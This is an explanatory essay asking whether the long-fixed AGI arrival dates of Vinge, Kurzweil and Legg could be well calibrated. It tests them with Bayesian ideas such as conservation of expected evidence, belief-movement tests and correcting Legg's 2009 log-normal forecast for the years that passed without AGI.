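# Can a forecast date for AGI stay unchanged for decades and still be well calibrated?

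## The three dates and how they were repeated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks. People have published dates for its arrival since the 1960s, and researchers still disagree about when it will arrive and, lately, about whether it already has. Three forecasters stand out for how long they kept their dates. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, and he had not withdrawn that date when he died in 2024. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google, has given 2029 since 1999. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind (now part of Google), settled on 2025 at about the same time, added 2028 in 2009 and has kept to it since.

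These forecasters named a year for AGI in the 1990s and kept it through roughly three decades of AI news, which on the face of it should have moved an attentive forecaster's date earlier or later. Their beliefs may have changed while the year stayed the same, since the single year people quote is only a small part of what a forecaster believes. The news may have been about what they expected, which would leave little reason to move. Or they may have grown attached to a number. To tell which explanation fits each forecaster, and so whether they weighed the evidence well, we need to know what each of them said and when.

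| Date | Forecaster | Headline statement |
|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | Vinge | Surprised if superhuman intelligence comes before 2005 or after 2030 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | AGI by 2029 |
| About 1999 to 2009 | Legg | Roughly human-level AGI in 2025 |
| 2003 | Vinge | The 1993 range is still reasonable |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2029 |
| End of 2009 | Legg | Most likely year 2025, average 2028 |
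| July 2010 | Vinge | Same schedule as in 1993 |
| August 2011 | Vinge | Surprised if it has not happened by 2030, barring catastrophe |
| December 2011 | Legg | Unchanged |
| 2023 | Legg | 50% by 2028 |
| June 2024 | Kurzweil | 2029 stands, though it will probably come sooner |
| 2025 | Kurzweil | No reason to adjust 2029 |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% for "minimal AGI" by 2028 |
| September 2026 | Legg | Still 50% by 2028 |
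| 25 November 2026 | Legg | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

### Vinge: surprised if after 2030

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon produce entities more intelligent than humans. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. He thought AI, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology could lead to it.

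The paper's abstract gives the time as within thirty years, which means by 2023. Vinge was more careful in the body, where he mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this sort of thing for thirty years. A date that is always thirty years away can never turn out wrong, so Vinge gave a fixed range, 2005 to 2030. Platt's complaint was fair. The same paper quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century, which had seven years left when Vinge spoke.

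People usually quote Vinge's date as 2030, but that is the end of a 25-year window centered on 2017 or 2018. Vinge attached no percentage to the window. He also didn't treat the event as certain, since his paper describes a world in which hardware stops improving in the early 2000s and the Singularity never comes. The window was fairly close to informed opinion at the time, at least on hardware. Vinge reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

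Vinge went back to the range at least three times. In a 2003 note, included in the annotated version of his essay published as Vinge (2013) in *Technological Singularity*, he called the range "reasonable". He kept the range but had evidently reread the argument too, because in another annotation he added what he considered the strongest case against him, which the original had left out. This was that programmers might never learn to organise powerful hardware into anything superhuman.

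In 2010 Vinge told an AI conference that friends had begun to ask whether things were on schedule. In his notes for the talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he wrote that he still held to the 1993 schedule and still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe. A year later an interviewer asked whether he still expected it "within 20-30 years", which, counted from 2011, would have moved the date to between 2031 and 2041. He replied that, barring something like a nuclear war, he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030 (Ottinger, 2011, *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*). He no longer mentioned the earliest date in his forecast, 2005, which had passed without a Singularity.

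### Kurzweil: by 2029

Kurzweil's date goes back to 1999, when he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled predicting that by 2029 a computer would reach AGI and pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* kept the 2029 date, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*.

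That book also introduced a second date, 2045, which causes some confusion. Kurzweil took the word "singularity" from Vinge but, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Welcome to the singularity*, added the idea that humans would merge with their machines. Kurzweil puts that merger in 2045. Vinge's Singularity starts with the first intelligence greater than a human's, so the Kurzweil date to compare with Vinge's 2030 is 2029.

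In the 2024 interview the host, Ira Flatow, asked whether 2029 still stood or whether it might now be earlier. Kurzweil said that he saw no reason to change the prediction, but then added that it would probably happen sooner. Taken at his word, he no longer regarded 2029 as his best guess, because he expected AI developers to get there before then. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he told Leo Laporte, a technology broadcaster who remembered hearing the same dates from him in 1999, that he still had no reason to adjust the date, and he described it as one of the more conservative predictions around. He was firmer on another podcast, *Moonshots*. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, an undated summary of that conversation, quotes him as still predicting 2029 and doubting that anyone would be convinced as early as 2026.

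Kurzweil has one practical reason to keep the year fixed. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor 20,000 dollars that a machine will pass a version of the Turing test by 2029, and the terms of the bet won't change if he changes his mind.

The date's position relative to other forecasts did change. Kurzweil told both interviewers about a conference at Stanford, held around 2000 to examine his forecast. He put attendance at about a thousand in one interview and several hundred in the other. By his account, the experts there agreed that machines would reach human level but expected it to take about a hundred years, and nobody else said thirty. So his date was an outlier at the start, but by 2025 he considered it cautious.

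### Reading a forecast that has numbers in it

Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil attached a probability to a year. Legg did, and his statements need a few terms from statistics.

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and gives each one a probability, so that the total comes to 100%. Suppose an engineer is asked when a tunnel will open. She thinks there is a 40% chance of 2027, a 20% chance of 2028, a 20% chance of 2029, and a 20% chance that a legal dispute will hold it up until 2034. There are three common ways to boil this down to one year:

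- The mode is the single most probable year, here 2027.
- The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. By the end of 2027 the engineer's probabilities add up to 40% and by the end of 2028 to 60%, so her median is 2028.
- The mean is the average of the years, each weighted by its probability: 0.4 × 2027 + 0.2 × 2028 + 0.2 × 2029 + 0.2 × 2034 = 2029.

She could therefore answer 2027, 2028 or 2029 without having changed her mind. Her answer can also stay the same when her beliefs change. If she learned that the dispute would last until 2044, her mean would move to 2031, but her mode and median would not change.

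A credible interval is a range that the forecaster believes contains the answer with a stated probability. For the engineer, 2027 to 2029 is an 80% credible interval. Vinge's window looks like a credible interval without a stated probability.

Calibration is different because it compares forecasts with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, if a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about seventy of them, the service is well calibrated at that level. A single day's weather would be very little evidence of whether the service is well calibrated.

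### Legg: 2025, then 2028

At the end of 2009 Legg, then working in neuroscience at University College London, published his yearly review of predictions on his blog. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) said that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. To be more precise, this time he gave a whole distribution, with a mode of about 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% credible interval from 2018 to 2036.

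Legg said outright that he had not become more pessimistic, though someone who saw only the headline years might conclude that his forecast had slipped by three years. The probability he gave to the years from 2030 to 2040 raised the average, just as the legal dispute does for the tunnel.

Readers of the blog objected to the interval more than to the year. Carl Shulman, who later became known for his own research on the future of AI, doubted that other people with similar knowledge would choose similar dates. If they would not, he argued, Legg could justify putting 90% on an eighteen-year window only by explaining why they were wrong. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power had given him similar estimates, though he admitted that this was probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive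 scientist at MIT who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right", Legg replied, adding that he did not expect cognitive science to be of much help in building AGI. Doubting one expert's discipline only partly answers Shulman's point that disagreement among experts is itself a reason to widen the interval.

On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote that he was once again leaving the prediction unchanged, on the assumption that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. He now named the shape of the curve: log-normal, which is a lopsided bell with a long tail towards later dates. For a log-normal curve the mode and the mean fix the median:

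median = mode^(1/3) × mean^(2/3)

where all three count years from the date of the forecast. From 2011, a mode of 2025 is 14 years away and a mean of 2028 is 17 years away. The formula gives a median of about 16 years, or 2027. When someone asked him around the same time for the year by which the chance reached 50%, Legg said 2028. For a forecast this rough a gap of one year means little, but it does show how 2028 passed from being the mean of a curve to being the year of even odds.

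Since then, Legg has mostly given even odds. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In December 2025 he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that there was a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he expected full AGI, which would also cover exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Kurzweil's definition is closer to full AGI, since he told Laporte that AGI should do what an expert in every field can do.

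By September 2026, OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Legg faced the opposite pressure, from people who said AGI had already arrived. They included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report, Legg told the *Financial Times* that the announcement was premature and stood by his 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

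Ten weeks later, on 25 November 2026, Legg revised his forecast. The news aggregator Digg reported that he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. The wording may matter, because "by 2028" can include 2028 itself, whereas "before 2028", read literally, ends with December 2027. If Legg meant the difference, he gave a higher probability to a shorter period, so his view changed by more than fifteen percentage points. Either way, this is the clearest revision in any of the three records, though the headline year is still 2028.

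### AI from 1993 to 2026

These dates mostly came too late to go through an AI winter, a period when money and interest drain out of the field. The second AI winter set in around 1987, when the market for expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) collapsed, and by the usual dating it was ending when Vinge wrote in 1993. Thinking Machines, the supercomputer company that had hosted the 1992 workshop, went bankrupt in the aftermath, in 1994. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. All three dates were in place by the 2000s, which were quiet years for the field. Statistical methods spread, and researchers with larger ambitions didn't talk about them. In the comments under his 2009 post, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would take them for cranks. In 2010, Vinge's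 starkest evidence of progress was that computer models and Bayesian statistics had taken over the sciences, which was a real change but a long way from a thinking machine. The pace picked up in 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional at Go in 2016, Google researchers published the transformer design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model and dealing with more than 370 outstanding problems. The same month, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. AI researchers and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting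 geopolitical events) had mostly expected less progress than there was, and only the heads of AI companies had tended to expect slightly too much.

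## What probability theory requires when new evidence arrives

To judge whether the three forecasters should have moved their dates, we need to know how much a piece of news should change a probability. Probability theory gives a precise answer if we know how likely the news was under each hypothesis. It also limits the changes that a forecaster can expect to make in future. But it doesn't require any minimum change, so a forecaster can keep the same probability for decades without breaking a rule if the evidence was equally likely under each hypothesis.

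### Conservation of expected evidence

Let H be the hypothesis that AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and let E be something the forecaster may observe next year, say that computing power gets cheaper at the usual rate. P(H) is her present probability for H. P(H|E) is the probability of H given E, meaning the one she should hold after learning that E happened, and P(H|not-E) is the one she should hold after learning that it didn't. Since E either happens or doesn't,

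P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not-E) P(not-E)

The first line splits H into two cases, and the second applies the definition of conditional probability to each. The right-hand side of the second line is an average of the two probabilities she might hold next year, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it. That average must equal the probability she holds today.

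Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave the rule the name that people who forecast AI still use. The theorem is much older, and statisticians know its general form as the law of total expectation. Yudkowsky drew out a consequence that matters for anyone with a long-standing forecast. If she is nearly sure that E will happen, then seeing E can raise her probability only a little, while not seeing it must lower her probability much more, because the expected rise and fall must balance.

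In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar requirement, the reflection principle, which concerns the opinions a person will actually hold later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x. On the supposition that you will give A probability x at a later time t, you should give it probability x now. Your present probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities you might give later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Briggs (2009) states the principle in roughly this form in *Distorted Reflection*.

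Reflection has exceptions that conservation lacks. *Diachronic Dutch Books* describes the typical counterexamples as cases in which a person suspects that she will forget something or reason wrongly. Someone with a fear of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once aboard, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate at home. Conservation still holds for her because it concerns what the evidence will support, not how she will react to it. So a forecaster in 2009 who foresaw excitement about AI in the 2020s didn't have to adjust his forecast in advance for excitement he expected to be an overreaction, but he did have to account for what he expected the evidence to show.

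The rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as AGI by the end of 2028. It also applies to the mean date, because a mean is an average, but not to the median date. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to 2028 and 40% to 2040, and a report due tomorrow will settle which year is right. Her median today is 2028. Tomorrow it will be 2028 with probability 60% and 2040 with probability 40%, an average of 2032.8, so she can rationally expect her median to rise by nearly five years on average. Her mean is 2032.8 today and, on average, will be the same tomorrow. The safest way to check Legg's record is therefore to use the probability he gave to AGI by 2028, not the year he named.

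### Changes a forecaster could have foreseen

A rational forecaster can sometimes predict which way her belief will move, but the average change she expects must be zero. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She can be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise, but this gives her no reason to raise it in advance, because the 99% chance of a one-point rise is balanced by a 1% chance of a ninety-nine-point fall.

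In many situations, then, people who believe something should expect to become surer of it as evidence comes in. A forecaster who was confident in 1999 that AGI would arrive by 2029 should have expected to be more confident by 2025, if she was right. Carlsmith also describes cases where a belief predictably moves the wrong way for a while. A boater thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. After a mile, she will probably see no sign saying "No waterfall", and the risk will rise to 10%, though she still expects to live.

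Conservation rules out a change that the forecaster could have made already. Carlsmith's main example involves GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Someone is 80% sure that it will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and hard to picture, so she guesses 20% and 10% for the two cases, which gives her 18% overall. Then GPT-6 comes out, as capable as she expected, and she jumps to 50% because she had never properly worked out what its release would mean.

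The inconsistency can cost money. Suppose she agrees beforehand to sell, for 30 dollars, a ticket that pays 100 dollars in a catastrophe, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 turns out frighteningly capable. At 20% she thinks the ticket will be worth 20 dollars, so the deal looks good. When the model arrives, she values the ticket at 50 dollars. If she buys it back at that price, she has lost 20 dollars whether or not a catastrophe happens. A more complete version of this trap is called a diachronic Dutch book. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes it as a series of bets offered at different times, each acceptable when offered, which together guarantee a loss. Van Fraassen defended reflection with such an argument, though some philosophers find reflection so implausible that they conclude the argument is flawed.

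Carlsmith thinks he made the mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these estimates imply that, faced with such systems, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding a catastrophe. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

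A short calculation shows how unusual such a jump should be. Say a forecaster's probability is p, and she thinks there is a chance q that it will later be at least x times as large. Those cases alone contribute at least q × x × p to the average of her later probabilities, and the average must equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. She should give at most a 50% chance to her probability ever doubling, and at most 10% to its rising tenfold. Legg's revision in November 2026 is well within these limits. Going from 50% to 65% is a rise by a factor of 1.3, and he could consistently have thought it up to 77% likely that he would get there. (This takes "by 2028" and "before 2028" as the same deadline.)

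The same reasoning favors steadiness to some extent. Someone who expected chatbots that could hold a conversation, and had worked out what they would imply, should react less to their arrival than people who had not thought about it. This can look like stubbornness to an outsider. But Carlsmith also warns that an old forecast may simply have been wrong, in which case it is better for the forecaster to say so and change it than to stay consistent to protect their reputation.

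Under conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster also can't count both E and not-E as support for the same hypothesis. P(H) is a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|not-E), so they can't both be higher than P(H). Yudkowsky illustrates this mistake with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison the same way.

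Spee could see the trick because he met many of the accused. An observer at a single trial hears only half of it, which is why, as Yudkowsky notes, scientists write down their predictions in advance. The three AGI forecasts have the same problem. We know what the forecasters said after AI made rapid progress, but not what they would have said after another twenty years of stagnation. A forecaster who treats a boom as confirming 2029, and would have treated a bust as the lull before a breakthrough, has no evidence for the date. This suspicion applies less to Vinge, because his 1993 paper described what failure would look like, with hardware leveling off in the early 2000s.

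### When a probability should stay where it is

So far the rule has only limited what a forecaster may expect. How far she should actually move depends on Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3. After observing E,

new odds = old odds × P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The forecaster should become more confident in the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1 and less confident if it is below 1. Philosophers call updating in this way conditionalization. A probability can rightly stay the same for three reasons.

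**The evidence was irrelevant.** Here the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose a forecaster in 1997 expected a special-purpose machine to beat the world chess champion at about that time whether or not AGI was coming by 2029. Deep Blue's victory should not have changed her AGI forecast, however impressive it seemed, and a defeat should not have changed it either.

When the evidence was almost fully expected, the likelihood ratio is slightly above 1, so the forecaster should change her forecast, but by too little to show in a round number. If the expected event had not happened, she would have had to change it a lot.

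**Evidence for and against H cancelled out.** One result is three times as likely if H is true than if it is false, and another is a third as likely. The product of these likelihood ratios is 1, so a forecaster who starts at 50% rises to 75% after the first result and returns to 50% after the second.

Each of these explanations implies something different about the forecaster's record. If the evidence was irrelevant, she should be able to say why, and preferably should have said so before the result came in, because it is easy to dismiss an awkward result afterwards. If the evidence was expected, she should have predicted it, and there should be some sign that she would have taken a failed prediction seriously. If good and bad news cancelled, her probability should have gone up and down in between, unless the news all came at once. We may not be able to see that, because the quotations are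 so far apart. Legg's statements from December 2011 and 2023 are twelve years apart, and his probability could have risen and fallen several times in that period without the changes showing in a list of headline years.

### How expected news adds up

The explanation that the news was expected is the most attractive one for a forecaster whose date rests on a trend, but it has a limit that is easy to miss. Take a forecaster who gives AGI by some date a probability of 50%. Her reasoning depends on a trend, and she is 95% sure that the trend will continue for another year. If it does, she will move to 52%, and if it fails, to 12%. Conservation holds:

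0.95 × 52% + 0.05 × 12% = 49.4% + 0.6% = 50%

Suppose a year of good news raises a forecaster's probability from 50% to 52%. Nobody would criticize her for still saying "about 50%". But if equally good news arrives every year, the changes add up. The first year moved her odds from 1 to 52/48, or about 1.083, and each further year multiplies them by 1.083 again. After twenty years her odds are about 5, which is a probability of 83%.

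| Continuations in a row | Chance of such a run, judged at the start | Odds of H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 1.08 | 52% |
| 5 | 79% | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | 64% | 2.23 | 69% |
| 20 | 47% | 4.96 | 83% |

Her climb from 50% to 83% follows the rule, even though she expected each year's news, because at the start she gave a run of twenty good years only a 47% chance, as the second column shows. In the other 53% of cases, the trend fails at least once and her probability ends up at about 20% on average. The two groups together average 50%, as the rule requires. One bad year offsets about twenty-five good ones, so nineteen good years and one bad one would leave her at 38%.

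Rounding doesn't hide the drift for long either. If she rounds her belief to the nearest ten points, she should report 60% after only three good years. If she kept reporting 50% through two decades of a trend that supported her reasoning, the unchanged forecast would need another explanation.

The real total could be smaller for two reasons. First, the calculation assumes that the twenty observations are independent given whether H is true, so each adds new information. Twenty reports of the same fall in chip prices should count as one observation. Successive years of one trend should count as more than one but fewer than twenty, because a trend that has held for ten years tells us something about the eleventh. Second, the calculation ignores that AGI has not arrived in the meantime, which lowers the probability that it will arrive by a fixed deadline. With either correction, the figure might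 stay well below 83%. The expected news would still be evidence, however, so having expected it is a good reason to leave a forecast unchanged for one year but a weaker reason to leave it unchanged for twenty.

### How much movement is enough

We might be able to tell whether a forecaster updates too little by looking only at her stated probabilities, without going through the history of AI. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed such a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It compares movement with the reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is zero when the forecaster is certain. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

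The proof needs only conservation. Call today's probability p and tomorrow's p′, and write E[…] for an average over what might happen. Conservation means that E[p′] = p, so

expected movement = E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

expected reduction in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p²

The forecaster with the trend can serve as a check. In one year she moves by 0.02 with probability 95% and by 0.38 with probability 5%, so her expected squared movement is 0.95 × 0.0004 + 0.05 × 0.1444 = 0.0076. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 and falls by the same amount on average, to 0.2424. Nearly all of her expected squared movement comes from the 5% chance of failure.

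If the question will eventually be settled, uncertainty ends at zero, so total expected movement must equal the initial uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a forecaster who starts at 50%. That movement can come from many small steps or one large one. Small steps add very little because each change is squared. Going from 50% to 100% in fifty one-point steps produces a total movement of only 0.005.

Suppose a forecaster says every year for thirty years that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a fixed deadline. Her movement and the fall in her uncertainty are both zero over that time, so they match. In the last year, AGI either arrives or misses the deadline, and her forecast goes to 100% or 0%. Either way, her movement is 0.5 squared, or 0.25, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.25. She passes the test at every stage, and would do so even if she had never read anything about AI.

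This is partly a peculiarity of 50%. Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test detects a tendency to drift towards or away from 50%, so it can't detect an error in a change that starts there. But they also prove that, whatever probability a forecaster starts from, there are circumstances in which she should barely move and still end up certain. Their example is a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe on one of the many days before it. If he makes none, an observer's confidence rises slightly each day, and the total movement is tiny. So however little a single forecast moves, that isn't enough to show that the forecaster is irrational.

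Unlike an unchanged forecast, one that swings widely is suspicious in itself. A single forecast that starts at 50% should reach a total movement of 5 or more at most 5% of the time, and the economists lower that threshold to about 2. A reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly calculated that a forecaster at 20% should see less than a 0.5% chance of going up to 30% and back ten times in a row.

The test can also detect forecasters who update too little, but only with many questions. In one of the economists' simulations, people who gave each new signal too little weight moved 27% less than their reduction in uncertainty required. For 200 separate questions that all start at 50%, the expected total movement is 50, and under the most cautious version of the test, a total below 14.6 is suspicious. For 20 questions, that version has no lower limit. Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg were all forecasting essentially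 the same event, so their records amount to roughly one question.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. Those people answered questions about current affairs and could revise their answers continually, so the result doesn't transfer directly to dates thirty years away. But it means we can't treat frequent revision as the healthy norm and steadiness as a departure from it.

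### What a headline year adds

This kind of test is even weaker for Vinge and Kurzweil, who gave only years. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if we know a forecaster's expected value for some quantity but not how uncertain she is about it, any sequence of values could be one that a rational person was very likely to report. Her forecasts could therefore be reasonable whether her mean date swings by ten years every January or never moves.

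Legg is the exception because he published an 18-year interval in 2009. If we treat his curve as a symmetrical bell, which it only roughly was, a 90% interval of that width means a standard deviation of about five and a half years and a variance of about 30. The expected sum of squared changes in a mean date, up to when the question is settled, equals the variance at the start. So in 2009 Legg should have expected the squared changes in his mean date to add up to about 30, for example through seven or eight revisions of two years each, or one late surprise of five or six years.

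We can't add up the changes Legg actually made, because he later quoted mostly the year of even odds, and this identity doesn't apply to that year. Even a total near zero would not be conclusive, since 30 is an average over everything that might have happened and much of the movement could come at the end. The identity does show that, given Legg's own forecast, a mean date fixed for decades would have been somewhat surprising, and not the natural result of having a good model.

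### Comparing a flat forecast with the evidence of its time

A person who ignores a piece of evidence passes the movement test, because her beliefs look exactly like those of someone who never received it. Augenblick and Rabin consider this result fair in some circumstances, since a rational person can miss a signal, though perhaps not a glaring one. They add that an observer who knew what evidence the forecaster had seen, and how she should have interpreted it, could reject any belief that differed from the correct one. Checking the AGI forecasts this way requires going back to what was known in 2000, 2012 or 2022 and working out what likelihood ratio each development deserved.

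Being wrong in the same direction year after year doesn't prove that a forecaster updated badly. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) examines professional forecasts of American interest rates and economic growth, which are biased and whose errors an outsider can predict from earlier errors. Economists had often taken such patterns as proof that forecasters waste information. The paper simulates forecasters who update perfectly by Bayes' theorem but, like real people, don't know which model of the economy is correct and have to learn it from the data. These ideal forecasters made the same kinds of errors.

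Short-run ups and downs carry little information about long-run behavior. Several models can fit the quarterly figures equally well and still imply different interest rates twenty years from now. In simulations by Farmer and colleagues, forecasters were still far from the truth after seventy years of learning, and their starting beliefs mattered for most of that time, even though they began fairly open-minded. When a pattern repeats often, as the seasons do, people learn it quickly, so this reason for slow learning no longer applies.

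AGI is a much harder case than interest rates because there are no earlier arrivals to learn from. A forecaster who started with a reasonable belief about how much computing power intelligence needs might have received very little evidence on that point for twenty years and could have been right to keep her date. But with so little evidence, a date kept from 1999 to 2020 may reflect what its author believed in 1999 more than anything learned since. To fault the forecaster, we would have to identify evidence available at the time that was considerably more likely under one date than under another, and show that her probabilities did not change in response.

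## The view that the belief changed while the year stayed

In 2011 Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and in September 2026 he gave even odds for the same year. The first forecast allowed about seventeen years and the second a little over two. If we assume that the chance of AGI arriving is the same in each year until it arrives, the 2011 forecast implies about 4% a year and the 2026 forecast about 26%. A person who goes from 4% to 26% has changed their view of how close AGI is, even though they still name the same year.

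This view is the best defense of an unchanged date. A forecaster can keep the same year while changing the probability they attach to it, the range of other years they take seriously, and what they would count as AGI. But part of the rise from 4% to 26% would have happened without any news. Most forecasters who name a year think AGI is more likely around that year than long before it, so the yearly chance they assign rises as the year approaches. To find out whether Legg's belief responded to evidence, we have to separate the effect of news from the effect of time passing.

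### What waiting does to a forecast

Suppose a plumber has promised to come one day this week, and you think each day from Monday to Friday is equally likely. On Monday morning, the chance that he comes by the end of Wednesday is 60%, and your median day is Wednesday. If he doesn't come on Monday or Tuesday, three days are left, so the chance that he comes by the end of Wednesday falls to 33% and your median day moves to Thursday. Both have changed even though you have learned only that he hasn't come yet.

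Conditioning on non-arrival means making the same correction to an AGI forecast: updating it on the fact that AGI has not arrived so far. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster originally gave to AGI arriving by time x. If it hasn't arrived by time t, the probability that it arrives by a later deadline D becomes

P(by D, given not by t) = (F(D) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The numerator is the probability that the original forecast gave to the period between now and the deadline. The denominator is all the probability that hasn't been ruled out. For the plumber, the fraction is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or one third.

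As years pass without AGI, the wait alone never raises the probability that it will arrive by a fixed deadline. How far the probability falls depends on how likely the forecaster thought AGI was in the years that have already passed. Someone who was always sure that AGI couldn't come before 2029 learns nothing from its absence in 2026, while someone who thought there was a good chance of it by 2026 learns quite a lot. To calculate the drop, we need the whole distribution and not just a headline year, and of the three forecasters only Legg published one.

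### Legg's 2009 curve, corrected for time

At the end of 2009 Legg gave a mode of about 2025 and a mean of 2028, and two years later he said the curve was log-normal. Counting from January 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean 18. A log-normal curve has two parameters, μ and σ, which are the average and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time. They fix the mode and the mean:

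mode = exp(μ − σ²)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the second by the first gives 18/15 = exp(1.5σ²), so σ² is about 0.122 and σ is about 0.35. Then μ is about 2.83, and the median, exp(μ), is 16.9 years, or late 2026.

The exact meaning of "by 2028" also matters, because a year makes a big difference when the deadline is close. In 2023, Patel read the 2011 prediction back to Legg in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Legg gave it a 50% chance and joked that once it was 2029, somebody would tell him he had been wrong. That more or less settles the deadline as the end of 2028, 19 years from the start. The 2009 curve puts 63% of its probability before then.

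The curve put 28% of its probability on dates before October 2023. The corrected chance of AGI by the end of 2028 was therefore (63 − 28) / (100 − 28), or 49%. The table repeats the calculation for Legg's later statements. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio that all the other evidence since 2009, taken together, would need to move the corrected figure to the one Legg gave.

| Date of statement | Deadline | 2009 curve, corrected for time | What Legg said | Likelihood ratio needed |
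|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | End of 2028 | 49% | 50% | About 1 |
| December 2025 | End of 2028 | 35% | 50% | 1.9 |
| September 2026 | End of 2028 | 28% | 50% | 2.6 |
| November 2026 | End of 2027 | 14% | 65% | 11 |
| November 2026, if he meant the end of 2028 | End of 2028 | 26% | 65% | 5.2 |

The curve also explains why Legg could leave his prediction unchanged in 2011. It has less than 2% of its probability before 2018, so two years without AGI were almost no evidence against it. For most of the 2010s, the passage of time alone gave a forecaster with this curve no reason to change it, so any reason had to come from news.

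By 2023, enough years had passed without AGI that Legg's probability for AGI by 2028 needed to fall. His 2009 forecast implied 63%, and in 2023 he said "50% by 2028", a drop of thirteen points that is almost exactly what the elapsed time required. It sounded like a repeat of the old forecast because the 2009 post never stated the 63%, which has to be worked out from the mode and the mean.

If waiting alone lowers Legg's probability from 63% to 49%, then everything else he learned between January 2010 and October 2023 had a combined likelihood ratio of about 1. Those years included the spread of deep learning, AlphaGo, the transformer and ChatGPT. These developments may have been roughly what he expected, or bad news may have offset them, but on this curve they did not make him any more confident of 2028 than he was in 2009.

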